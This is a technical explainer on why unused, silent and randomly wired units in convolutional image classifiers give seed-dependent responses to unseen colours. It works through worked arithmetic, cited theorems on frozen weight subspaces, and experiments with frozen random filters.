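# How unused and randomly wired units in convolutional networks respond to inputs absent from training

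## What are unused, redundant and randomly wired units?

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly for images, that passes its input through layers of arithmetic. Its weights, the numbers that determine this arithmetic, start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training seldom uses the whole network. Some weights may never move from their starting values, some parts may output zero on every training image, and others may duplicate their neighbours' output. This hardly matters on images like those used in training. But these weights and parts can affect the output on an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input absent from the training data. Two networks that differ only in their random starting values may therefore give different answers on such an input.

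A small network might learn to tell squares from circles using images in which every shape is pure red on a black background. If it is then given a blue square, it will still output an answer, as it does for any image of the right size, but nothing in its training images indicated how it should treat blue. Finding where the answer comes from requires following the blue square into the first layer.

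### From pixels to units

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with values usually between 0 and 255. These grids are called channels (*Dive into Deep Learning*, chapter section *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*) or, in an input image, colour planes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that yellow in this encoding is red and green together without blue. A pure red square on a black background appears as a bright patch in the red plane, while the green and blue planes contain only zeros.

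The first layer slides small blocks of weights, the filters, over the image. Each filter has one slice per colour plane. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, note that many successful networks use slices of 3 × 3 weights here, which makes 27 weights per filter. At every position the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then adds one further number, the bias. The documentation of PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the convolutional layer in a widely used software library, gives the rule for any number of input channels; for a colour image it comes to

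output = bias + (red slice ⋆ red plane) + (green slice ⋆ green plane) + (blue slice ⋆ blue plane)

where ⋆ stands for the sliding multiply-and-add. The three colours contribute separately and meet only in the sum. On a pure red shape the last two terms are zero, whatever weights the green and blue slices contain.

A function called ReLU, max(0, z), then keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting grid is an output channel, and a filter together with its output channel is a unit. Later layers work the same way, except that their filters slide over the previous layer's channels instead of colour planes. The last layer turns its input into a score for each possible answer.

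The starting values of the weights are the initialisation. PyTorch by default draws each one uniformly from a range that depends on the size of the filter, and for a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image the range is about −0.19 to 0.19. The random seed, a single number, fixes all these draws, so a different seed means a different starting network. From there training proceeds by gradient descent. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, writes the update as

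new weight = old weight − α × ∂L/∂w

where L, the loss, measures how wrong the outputs are and α, the learning rate, is a small constant. The gradient ∂L/∂w is itself a product of two things: an error signal that arrives from the output side, and the value that came in through that weight. (In a convolutional layer these products add up over all positions.) If the incoming value is zero on every training image, the gradient is zero too and the weight stays where it was, a fact on which Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, build a proof. In the red-shapes network this is the fate of every green and blue weight in the first layer, provided that black really enters as zero. Some programs subtract an average colour from each image first, and then a blank plane is no longer a plane of zeros.

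Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, even weights that receive no signal from the data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, for example, 20,000 steps would shrink such a weight to about 37% of its starting value. The blue slice becomes fainter but keeps the pattern of positive and negative weights that the seed produced.

If we ignore weight decay and scale pixel values from 0 to 1, all nine blue values under a filter in the middle of the blue square equal 1, so the filter outputs its bias plus the sum of nine random weights. With PyTorch's default initialisation, that sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one third. Before the bias is added, it is positive for about half the filters and negative for the other half, depending on the random seed. The second layer therefore receives a combination of active and inactive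 channels that depends heavily on chance. This combination was not learned in training, but it may still be useful, because a random filter sliding over a square produces a roughly square pattern.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

"Unused" can refer to at least four conditions with different causes. The first, an untrained weight, is a single weight that training left at its initial value, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay. The other three are properties of whole units.

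A silent unit outputs zero on every training input. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls such a unit an inactive neuron, treats each filter of a convolutional layer as a neuron, and reserves the word "dead" for a neuron that becomes inactive during training and remains so. Under ReLU, a silent unit passes no error signal back to its own filter, so the filter stops changing. Its weights are not necessarily random, though people often assume they are. If the unit fell silent after a thousand training steps, its filter still reflects that training. Usage also varies between papers. Evci counts a unit as dead if replacing its output with a constant barely increases the loss, a definition that includes units that always output the same positive number.

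A redundant unit can be removed with almost no change in the outputs on familiar inputs, because other units carry the same information. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses an algebraic version of this idea, in which a unit is redundant if its activity across a dataset is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. Removing a unit that meets this definition can still change the outputs substantially unless the remaining weights are adjusted. Suppose two units always output the same value u, and the next layer multiplies one by 5 and the other by −4, so that together they contribute u. Removing the second unit changes the contribution to 5u, and the remaining weight must be reset from 5 to 1 to restore it.

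A weakly used unit is active on familiar inputs but contributes little to the output there. The nearest term in Casper and colleagues is "prunable", which describes units that one can drop without significantly changing the output. A unit may contribute little because it is rarely active, because its outgoing weights are tiny, or because later layers discard its signal. Such a unit can carry information that no other unit has, in which case it is not redundant.

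| | On the training images | What a new input could change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weight | Usually multiplies zero, so its value has no effect | The incoming value is no longer zero, and a random number enters the sum |
| Silent unit | Outputs zero everywhere | The sum rises above zero, and the next layer receives a channel that had always been blank |
| Redundant unit | Repeats what other units supply | The units stop agreeing |
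| Weakly used unit | Active, but with little effect on the output | Its activity grows, or the stronger activity around it drops away |

The right-hand column follows from the arithmetic and shows only what is possible; how often it happens has to be measured. It is better established that networks contain many redundant and weakly used units. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the normal size to four times it. They switched off random sets of units to see how many predicted labels stayed the same, and separately counted how many units could be reconstructed from the rest of their layer. In most of their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units. However, they tested on images of the same kind as the training images, and a unit that is superfluous on those may not be superfluous on others. For example,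 two filters with identical red slices and different blue slices produce the same output on purely red images, but their outputs can differ when an image contains blue.

### Trained for red, random for blue

The four conditions can also occur together within one unit. In the red-shapes network, training may shape a first-layer unit's red slice into a good edge detector but leave its blue slice at its random initial values. The unit is neither silent nor weakly used. Ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, could well show that the classifier depends on it. A search for dead or prunable units would therefore miss it, even though its response to a blue square depends on random initial weights.

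The name for this is a randomly wired unit: one whose incoming or outgoing weights are still wholly or partly at their random initial values. The outgoing side matters as well. If a unit has been silent since the first training step, the weights through which the next layer reads it have only ever multiplied zero, so they too have kept their starting values. Should an unfamiliar image switch the unit on, its signal would pass into the next layer through random connections. ("Randomly wired neural networks" in the sense of Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, are a different subject: a random graph decides which layers connect to which, and training then learns the weights as usual.)

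Wholly untrained colour slices, such as the blue one, occur mainly with simple artificial datasets, because photographs vary in all three colour planes. Chowers and Weiss compared how strongly first-layer filters respond to coarse and fine patterns before and after training on photographs, and found a correlation close to zero. Their measure averages over all the filters in the layer, so it could miss a few that barely changed.

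### When the data leave the answer open

Even a network whose weights have all been trained can respond to a new colour in a way that depends on the random seed. This is due to underspecification, which means that many different networks fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Many solutions satisfy the system, and something other than the equations determines which one is used.

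An example with two cues makes this concrete. Suppose every square in the training set is red and every circle is green. A rule that goes by colour and a rule that goes by shape both score 100%, and they disagree only about green squares and red circles, which never occur. Write the output as

output = w₁ × (1 if red) + w₂ × (1 if square)

with a target of 1 for red squares and 0 for green circles. The data demand that w₁ + w₂ = 1 and nothing else. Because the two cues are always on or off together, gradient descent applies the same correction to both weights at every step, and the difference between them never changes. Start from 0.3 and −0.1 and training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Start from −0.2 and 0.2 and it ends at 0.3 and 0.7. Given a green square, the first model outputs 0.3 and the second 0.7, so with a cut-off at one half they give opposite answers. Both weights moved in both runs. What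 survived from the initialisation was a difference between weights, which one would not find by looking for weights that had stayed still.

The seed can affect a deep network in less tidy ways than it affects a sum of two weights. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification from a model's behavior. They retrain the same model with choices such as the seed changed, confirm that ordinary test performance is unaffected, and look for variation on specially designed inputs. They contrast this variation with failures caused by the training data, such as a skin-lesion classifier's reliance on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Failures of that kind should recur with every retraining, whereas those caused by underspecification may appear with some seeds and not others.

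### Three kinds of unseen colour

An unseen colour is a combination of red, green and blue values that never occurred in training, or never occurred on the relevant object. Three different cases fit this description, and much of the disagreement about how to interpret a strange response to colour comes from treating them as the same.

The simplest case is a colour channel that was blank in every training image, such as blue when a network is trained only on red images. If blank means zero, the first-layer weights for that channel are certainly untrained.

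The effect of a new mixture of familiar planes is less clear-cut. If a network trained on red shapes and on green shapes receives a yellow one, training has reached both slices, and the response before ReLU is the red contribution plus the green contribution plus the bias. Yellow can still activate a unit that neither colour activates alone. For example, a unit with a bias of −0.5 that gets 0.4 from red and 0.4 from green is silent on either colour, but its response to yellow is 0.3. If the network is instead trained only on yellow shapes and tested on red ones, the two-cue arithmetic applies almost unchanged. On black backgrounds, the red and green planes always had identical values during training, so the difference between a filter's red and green slices is still partly or wholly random.

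A familiar colour can also appear on a new object. For example, blue may have filled the backgrounds of the training images without ever appearing on a shape. The blue slices would then have had plenty of training, so untrained first-layer weights would be a poor explanation if the network mishandled a blue square. The later layers, or the cue the network learned to use, are more likely causes.

Some experiments fit more than one case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze-playing agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them with red, green and blue lines. A red or green line is a new mixture because it uses only one of yellow's two colour planes. The blue line's category depends on the background. Against textured backgrounds, blue was a familiar colour on a new object. Against black backgrounds, the yellow line did not appear in the blue plane, but whether that plane was entirely blank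 depends on the colours of the maze walls and of the mouse that represents the agent.

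## Why does training leave some weights random, and what do they do with a new colour?

The blue weights of the red-shapes network keep their random starting values because every term in their gradient has a factor of zero. Take the weight w at row a and column b of one filter's blue slice. If w rises slightly, the filter's sum at position (i, j) of an image rises by the same amount times the blue pixel value at (i + a, j + b). Write δ(i, j) for the error signal, the rate at which the loss L changes with that sum. Adding up the effects over all positions and images gives

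∂L/∂w = Σ (over images) Σ (over positions) δ(i, j) × blue(i + a, j + b)

The layers above the first affect only the error signals δ in the gradient of the blue weight w. Each error signal is multiplied by a blue pixel value, so if blue is zero in every training image, the gradient is zero and w does not change, however many layers there are and whatever they compute. The gradient of the red weight at the same row and column uses the same error signals but multiplies them by red pixel values, so training does change that weight. Momentum and Adam, two popular refinements of gradient descent, also leave w unchanged because they compute each step from past gradients, which are all zero.

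### A blue patch under two seeds

The strength of the filter's response to blue depends on the spread of its initial weights. Kaiming initialisation, a common rule for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the filter. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 inputs, so each weight has a standard deviation of √(2/27), or about 0.27. For a uniform blue patch of intensity 1, the sum of the nine blue weights has a standard deviation three times that, about 0.82, compared with one third under PyTorch's narrower default.

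Suppose the classifier has just two first-layer units. Unit A is active on red squares, unit B is active on red circles, and both have a bias of −0.1. The network averages each unit's output over the shape and computes a score of A minus B, where a positive score means "square". Train it with two seeds, and suppose that both versions classify every red shape correctly. With the first seed, unit A happens to have a blue slice with rows (0.31, −0.12, 0.22), (0.05, 0.40, −0.27) and (0.18, −0.33, 0.26), which add up to 0.70, while the blue slice of unit B adds up to −0.50. With the second seed the two sums are −0.90 and 0.60. In the interior of a blue shape, the units then produce these outputs after ReLU:

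| Blue intensity | Seed 1: A and B | Seed 1: score | Seed 2: A and B | Seed 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 and 0 | +0.075 | 0 and 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0 | +0.25 | 0 and 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 0 | +0.60 | 0 and 0.50 | −0.50 |

At very low intensities, the biases keep the output of both units at zero. Above an intensity of about 0.15, one unit activates and the score rises linearly. The first network outputs "square" and the second "circle". Each would give the same output for a blue square and a blue circle, at least as long as the interior of the shape dominates the average, because the interiors are identical. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities turns a larger gap between scores into higher confidence, so a brighter blue produces a more confident output, although nothing in the training data supports it.

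Unit A responds differently at the edges of the shape. Under the first seed, the columns of its blue slice add up to 0.54, −0.05 and 0.21. On the left edge of a blue square, only the second and third columns lie over blue, for a sum of 0.16. On the right edge, only the first and second do, for a sum of 0.49. By chance, then, the unit responds about three times as strongly to right edges as to left ones, before the bias is added.

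Using a realistic number of units doesn't average out the randomness, because networks usually scale their weights so that sums stay roughly the same size at any width. Suppose a network has 64 units with no biases, half with an outgoing weight of +1/8 and half with −1/8. Over many seeds, its score on a blue patch of intensity 1 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.48. With 6,400 units and outgoing weights of ±1/80, the standard deviation is still about 0.48.

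### Planes that always agree

Part of a filter can stay random even when no plane is blank. If a program copies greyscale images into all three colour planes, training changes the sum of the red, green and blue weights at each place in the filter but not the differences between them, as with the two weights in the example of red squares and green circles.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether a language model could tell from a network's weights what its training images had been. Two of the networks had learned from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in greyscale. Under PyTorch's default initialisation, two weights can start at most 0.385 apart, and this limit should still hold after training on such images. The largest gaps between colour planes in these networks were 0.367 and 0.345, both within the limit.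 However, two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below it, with largest gaps of 0.383 and 0.382, because training had barely changed their first layers. In one of them, 95.8% of the first-layer weights were still within their initial range. Staying below the limit is therefore weak evidence of greyscale training, although a gap above it would rule out training purely on greyscale images.

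If such a network receives a red shape, only the red slice of its weights affects the response. That slice is one third of the three slices' sum, which training has shaped, plus a remainder that comes entirely from the initialisation. Under the Kaiming rule and without weight decay, the remainder alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.67 in the interior of a red patch of intensity 1. The response is therefore partly learned and partly random, and we cannot tell from the output which part decided it.

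Blank planes and identical planes both leave some directions of the input unused. A direction here is any fixed way of changing several input values together, such as raising red and lowering green by the same amount. If no training input has any component along a direction, gradient descent leaves the weights' component along it unchanged. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of all such directions the frozen subspace. They also point out that some directions must go unused whenever a layer has more inputs than there are training examples, however varied the examples are. This hardly affects 3 × 3 filters in the first layer, which have 27 inputs and receive thousands of patches from even a few images, but it can affect a wide layer near the output.

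Researchers have checked that frozen weights do some harm in linear networks, which have no ReLU. For example, *Minnorm training* (2018) compares a network trained by ordinary gradient descent with one whose frozen weights the researchers removed by hand, and the second made smaller errors on test data.

### A lower limit on the leftover response

Melamed and colleagues prove how large the effect of frozen weights must be at least, in a setting simple enough for a proof. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output:

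N(x) = Σ uᵢ × max(0, wᵢ · x)

The network has no biases. Its first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, half that of the Kaiming rule above. Each output weight uᵢ is set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed while gradient descent trains the first layer to separate two classes. The training data lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ directions that no training input uses. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072 inputs, and if the blue channel is blank in every training image, ℓ = 1,024.

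Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel values change. (The gradient in the derivation above was the one with respect to the weights.) Take any input x₀ from the data subspace and let k be the number of units active on it. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initialisation, the part of this gradient that lies along the unused directions has a length of at least

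√(kℓ / 2md)

For the image without blue, ℓ/d is one third. If half the units are active, the bound is √(1/12), or about 0.29, and the chance that it fails is below one in 10²⁷. If green is missing as well, the bound rises to 0.41. The formula does not include the number of training images or the length of training.

The proof uses the fact that Gaussian weights have the same distribution after any rotation, so we can assume that the data occupy the first d − ℓ coordinates and are always zero in the last ℓ. Training never changes the weights on those last coordinates, as shown at the start of this section. These frozen weights also don't affect which units are active on x₀, because they multiply zeros there. The active set is therefore statistically independent of the frozen weights, as if they had been drawn at random after training. Along the unused directions, the gradient is the sum of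 uᵢ times the frozen weights of unit i, over the k active units. These k terms are independent Gaussian vectors, and their sum has variance k/(md) in each of ℓ coordinates, so its squared length is about kℓ/(md). A standard inequality shows that the squared length almost never falls below half of that, which gives the factor 2 in the formula.

The bound of 0.29 applies to the steepest unused direction, and a new colour is unlikely to point that way. Filling the whole blue plane with ones is a step of length 32 (the square root of 1,024). A step of that length in the steepest direction would change the output by at least 9 if the slope stayed constant. But the steepest direction is a speckle of positive and negative blue values that matches the network's random weights, and real pixels cannot go below zero. Uniform blue is an ordinary direction by comparison, and to first order it changes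 the output by an amount with a standard deviation of √(kℓ/md), or 0.41. Melamed and colleagues intended the result for adversarial examples, which are small changes computed to make a network err, and it fits those much better than it fits colours.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a wrong answer, because units can switch on or off along the way. Theorem 5.1 therefore constructs a change to the input that flips the sign of the output. The change is the sum of the frozen weights of all units with a negative output weight, minus the sum for all units with a positive one, scaled to a suitable length. For an input with a positive output, this raises the active units that push the output down and none of those that push it up. For an input with a negative output, the change has the opposite sign. Apart from its sign and length, the same pattern of unused pixels works for every input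 in the data subspace.

However, the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which permits at most three hidden units for the image without blue. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and it may well be one, but the theorem currently covers no realistic image classifier of this size. The upper limit on the length of the guaranteed change is also large. It is at least 20 times the output N(x₀), so for an output of 2 it exceeds the length of a fully blue plane.

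### How far the response keeps growing

In the two-unit example, the score grew linearly past the threshold. In a ReLU network of any depth without biases, the scores for a pure blue shape on black are exactly proportional to its intensity, because doubling the intensity doubles every sum in every layer. Biases add thresholds at low intensities.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove a related statement for steps that start from a familiar input instead of a black image. They keep the two-layer setting but replace ReLU with a smooth function whose slope never falls below a positive constant, so no unit switches off completely. If the data leave a fixed share of the directions unused and the network is wide enough, the slope along the unused directions hardly changes over distances that are short compared with √ℓ, and the output changes almost linearly.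 In the notation above, √ℓ is 32 for a blank blue plane. The constants in the proof are loose, and at this image size they would not cover a step as long as a fully blue plane unless the smooth function were already nearly linear. The paper also reports that Haldar and colleagues extended the 2023 result from linear subspaces to clustered data in 2024.

### Convolutional and deeper networks

The zero gradient carries over to convolutional networks, because its derivation needs only a first layer that multiplies and adds. It also holds when all the layers train together. The numerical bounds do not carry over, and Melamed and colleagues name convolutions as a subject for future work. They also trained all layers of a five-layer ReLU network, with 100 units per layer, on seven points along a line in the plane. The boundary between the two classes again passed close to the points in the unused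 direction. This suggests that the effect does not depend on having only two layers, although seven points in two dimensions are much simpler data than images.

The size of a coloured patch affects a convolutional filter's response less than a fully connected unit's. A fully connected unit adds up all the pixels with separate random weights, so a 10 × 10 blue square in a 32 × 32 image shifts its sum by a standard deviation of 0.26 under the Kaiming rule. A convolutional filter covers nine pixels at a time, so at every interior position of the same square its sum shifts by the full standard deviation of 0.82, and it would shift by the same amount at interior positions of a smaller square. A small patch may still have less effect later if the network averages each channel over the whole image.

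Batch normalisation can amplify the random response to a new colour. This common step subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. Once the network is in use, the step uses the values recorded during training. If a channel's sums had a standard deviation of only 0.2 on red shapes during training, the step multiplies them by five, so a random blue contribution of 0.82 becomes about 4.

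The second layer then receives an unfamiliar mixture of channels. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026), a paper on how brains and machines might learn without the standard gradient calculation, extends the argument to every layer. Since every update is an error signal times the incoming activations, the learned part of a layer's weights is a combination of activation patterns that occurred during training. If an input produces a pattern outside the span of those patterns, the initial weights determine how the layer responds to the unfamiliar part.

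In the red-shapes network, the first layer's sums at any one position depend on nine red pixel values, so the sums from its 64 filters can vary in only nine directions. A blue shape can add as many as nine more. After ReLU, however, the outputs can span more directions than the sums did, so some of the new pattern will overlap with patterns that the second layer has been trained on. The second layer's response to blue therefore depends on both its learned and its initial weights, and the pattern it responds to also comes from random first-layer weights.

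Kang and colleagues tested the idea on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Over 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and five seeds, the directions to which the output was sensitive came to line up loosely with the directions in which the activations varied. Capturing most of the sensitivity took many more directions than capturing most of the activity, and directions with little activity accounted for a substantial part of the sensitivity. One reason they give is that activations change during training, so a direction with little activity at the end may have had more earlier and affected the weights then. Anyone who looks only at the finished network will overestimate how much of a deep layer is still random. The experiment measured sensitivity around familiar photographs and did not test unseen colours.

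The size of the initial weights also matters. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) reports that two-layer linear networks never learn directions without variance, but that these directions have a negligible effect if the initial weights are small. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a similar result in non-linear networks. It compares "rich" networks, whose internal patterns change a great deal in training, with "lazy" ones, whose patterns stay near their random start. The rich networks compressed directions that were irrelevant to the task, and noise outside the data disturbed these networks less as the number of unused directions grew. This can be consistent with a frozen subspace, because frozen weights can stay where they started and still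 lose influence if they started small and the trained weights grew large around them. These were small networks on artificial tasks such as XOR, in which the answer depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. Where a standard image classifier with Kaiming weights falls between rich and lazy depends on its width, its learning rate and many other factors.

### When a blank plane is not zero

Most image programs normalise their inputs by subtracting one constant from each colour plane and dividing the result by another. If the first constant is the plane's own average over the training images, a permanently blank plane stays at zero. But programmers often borrow constants from other datasets. For blue, they commonly use 0.406 and 0.225, computed on the ImageNet collection of photographs, which turn a pixel value of 0 into −1.8. Even constants from the right dataset shift a black background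 below zero if the images also contain something bright. In Ahmed's networks for handwritten characters, the background had a value of −0.47.

Let c be the value of the blank plane after normalisation. Each term in a blue weight's gradient is now δ × c, so the whole gradient is c times the sum of the error signals, which is the gradient of the filter's bias. (This is only approximate at the border of the image, because many networks surround the image with zeros.) Under plain gradient descent, if training moves the bias by B, it moves each of the nine blue weights by cB. On the training images, these nine changes add 9c²B to the filter's sum, on top of the B from the bias itself. With c = −1.8, the blue slice contributes about 29 times as much as the bias. Training therefore does change the blue weights, but on red shapes they act only as a second bias that changes much faster during training.

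Because all nine receive the same update, the differences between them remain those of the initialisation. Their sum is now partly a product of training, and this matters once a blue patch appears. Blue at full intensity has a normalised value of 2.6 instead of −1.8, a rise of 4.4, and the filter's sum changes by

4.4 × (initial sum of the blue slice + 9cB)

If training raised the bias by B = 0.05, the second term is −0.81, about as large as one standard deviation of the first. So a bright blue patch tends to push a unit in the opposite direction to the one training moved its bias. This tendency could recur across seeds and look like a learned response to blue. It is learned in a sense, but from images without blue, and it reflects only how active the unit had to be on red shapes. The factor of 4.4 also enlarges the random part.

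Batch normalisation directly after the convolution largely removes this effect. It subtracts each channel's average, so adding a constant to a channel does not change the output, and the error signals for that channel add up to zero. The gradient for the blue weights is c times that sum, so they again receive no training, except from the image border.

### Shrinkage by weight decay

Melamed and colleagues work out how far weight decay shrinks the untrained weights under plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ: each step multiplies an untrained weight by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps the remaining fraction is

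(1 − ηλ)^T

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, 61% of the initial weight remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. For a training set of 50,000 images in batches of 128, these step counts are about 26 and 256 passes through the data. The standard deviation of a Kaiming filter's response to a blue patch of intensity 1 falls from 0.82 to 0.50 after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01 after 100,000.

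The learning rate usually falls during training, which slows the shrinkage. If it drops from 0.1 to 0.01 halfway through the 100,000 steps, about 6% of each weight remains. The optimiser matters too. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, follows the same formula. With typical settings, such as a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, 37% remains after 100,000 steps. Older programs instead add the decay term to the gradient before Adam processes it. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, and for an untrained weight the decay term is the entire gradient, so even a tiny decay coefficient produces steps of nearly full size. At a learning rate of 0.001, an untrained weight of 0.27 shrinks to almost zero within a few thousand steps. Two training runs described as "Adam with weight decay" can therefore leave very different amounts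 of randomness.

Shrinking the blue slice weakens the response but does not make it correct. If the slice shrinks to zero, the filter's sum on a blue square is just its bias, and the network cannot distinguish the square from an empty black image. It therefore gives both the same output, and if the training set contained no empty images, that output may also depend on the seed.

### Directions that photographs barely use

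Photographs seldom leave a colour plane blank, but they use some directions far more than others, and the same theory covers this case. In the simplest linear network, ignoring noise in the training labels, Advani and Saxe find that the gap between a weight component and its ideal value shrinks as

gap after time t = initial gap × e^(−λt/τ)

where λ here stands for the amount of variation in the training inputs along that direction (not the decay coefficient) and τ is a constant set by the learning rate. A frozen direction is the special case λ = 0. A direction with little variation does get trained, but slowly, and until training catches up, its weights are mostly initialisation.

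This matters for colour because the colour planes of ordinary photographs are strongly correlated. In the cat and dog photographs that Ahmed used, the correlation between red and green was 0.932. If both planes vary equally, the direction in which red and green rise together has about 28 times the variation of the direction in which red rises and green falls. By the time the gap along the second direction has shrunk to 37% of its initial size, the gap along the first has shrunk by a factor of more than a trillion. Strongly saturated reds and greens, unlike greys and browns, depend on the second, slower direction. However, five times as much training would bring the slower gap below 1%, so a long run may well leave nothing of interest.

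The imbalance is more extreme over whole images. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 98 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variation and 216 hold 95%. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so each holds on average about one five-hundredth as much variation as a direction in the top 98. Artificial images can also have nearly blank colour planes. JPEG compression, for example, can leave faint traces of blue around a pure red shape. Variation is proportional to the square of the pixel value, so the weights for a blue plane that never exceeds 2 out of 255 train at least 16,000 times more slowly than those for a plane at full intensity, and for most purposes they are still frozen.

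The formula describes a linear model, so classifiers with non-linear layers and a different loss may deviate from it. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reports that classifier training also converges more slowly in directions where the data vary little, and that the lag grows as the data become closer to low-dimensional.

Chowers and Weiss have a more specific formula for the first layer of convolutional networks, derived for a two-layer linear network on image patches. It gives the average strength of the filters along each patch direction as the sum of a learned term and a leftover from the initialisation. Early in training, the learned term is proportional to the typical size of the patches' component along that direction. In a barely used direction, it therefore stays small for a long time, and the leftover can dominate. The leftover disappears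 only as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero. They found that the learned term fits the first layers of VGG and ResNet, two standard photograph classifiers, very well. They also found that the strengths hardly depend on the seed, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between differently initialised VGG networks.

Despite this agreement, the first layer could still retain some differences that depend on the random seed, because the strengths are averages over all filters. Two networks trained from different seeds could respond to the difference between red and green with almost the same average strength, but differ in which filters respond and in the signs of those responses.

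## Can units with random filters be useful?

The weights of a random filter are drawn once and then stay fixed, so the same image patch always gives the same number, and different patches usually give different numbers. Training can fit the later layers to these numbers much as it would to the output of a learned filter. Researchers have measured how well this works by freezing filters at their initial values and training the rest of the network.

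### Random filters below a trained classifier

In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues passed photographs through a single layer of random filters and trained only a linear classifier on the output. The system recognised 53% of the objects in Caltech101, a collection with 101 categories. Training the filters as well raised this only to 54.2%.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied why units with random filters can be useful. Their units slide a filter over a small region, square each result and add up the squares. They prove that, whatever the weights, such a unit responds most, among all inputs of a given strength, to a regular pattern of stripes or, for some filters, to a uniform patch. The strongest frequency in the filter determines the width and direction of the stripes, and their position doesn't affect the response. A unit with a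 random filter therefore already detects one kind of stripe. The proof is exact only for a filter that wraps around the borders of its region. For ordinary filters the paper gives an error bound, but with the 6 × 6 filters and 20 × 20 regions in its illustrations, the permitted error is larger than the strongest possible response.

The experiments used greyscale images and 11 network designs, with filters from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16. On CIFAR-10, the best design with random filters reached 53.2% accuracy and the best with trained filters reached 59.5%, compared with 28.2% for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. Training improved every design, but many trained networks did worse than random ones with a different filter size or a different way of pooling neighbouring outputs. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a network with 48 random filters reached 95.2%, compared with 96.1% for a similar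 trained network with fewer filters.

### Training only the mixture

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every filter larger than 1 × 1 in deep classifiers at its random initial values and trained everything else. A 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, so it only computes a weighted sum of the incoming channels. On CIFAR-10, freezing lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points in networks that place 1 × 1 filters after the larger ones, and by at least 16 points in networks that do not. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points in the first group and by 35 points in ResNet-18, which belongs to the second.

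The explanation is a line of algebra. If F₁ and F₂ are two random filters and x is the input, then

a₁(F₁ ⋆ x) + a₂(F₂ ⋆ x) = (a₁F₁ + a₂F₂) ⋆ x

so a weighted sum of two outputs is the output of a single new filter. By training a₁ and a₂, the network builds filters it needs out of random ones. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, with their 27 weights, 27 random filters are almost always enough to build any other.

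In practice a ReLU or a normalisation step often comes between the two layers, and then the equation no longer holds exactly. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore built a version of ResNet-18 in which a trained 1 × 1 layer directly follows each larger one, and increased the number of random filters that feed into it. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, from a single run each:

| Network | Larger filters frozen | All filters trained |
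|---|---|---|
| No added 1 × 1 layers | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Added layers, usual number of filters | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| Added layers, 8 times as many | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Added layers, 64 times as many | 72.5% | 71.9% |

On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with 128 times as many random filters reached 91.9% accuracy, slightly above the 91.6% of an ordinary trained network. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frozen filters prevent overfitting. But the margin is hardly larger than the variation between runs, and it depends on an unusual design that omits normalisation and ReLU between the two layers. When they restored both in a network with 64 times as many filters, trained filters reached 94.7% and random filters 93.3%.

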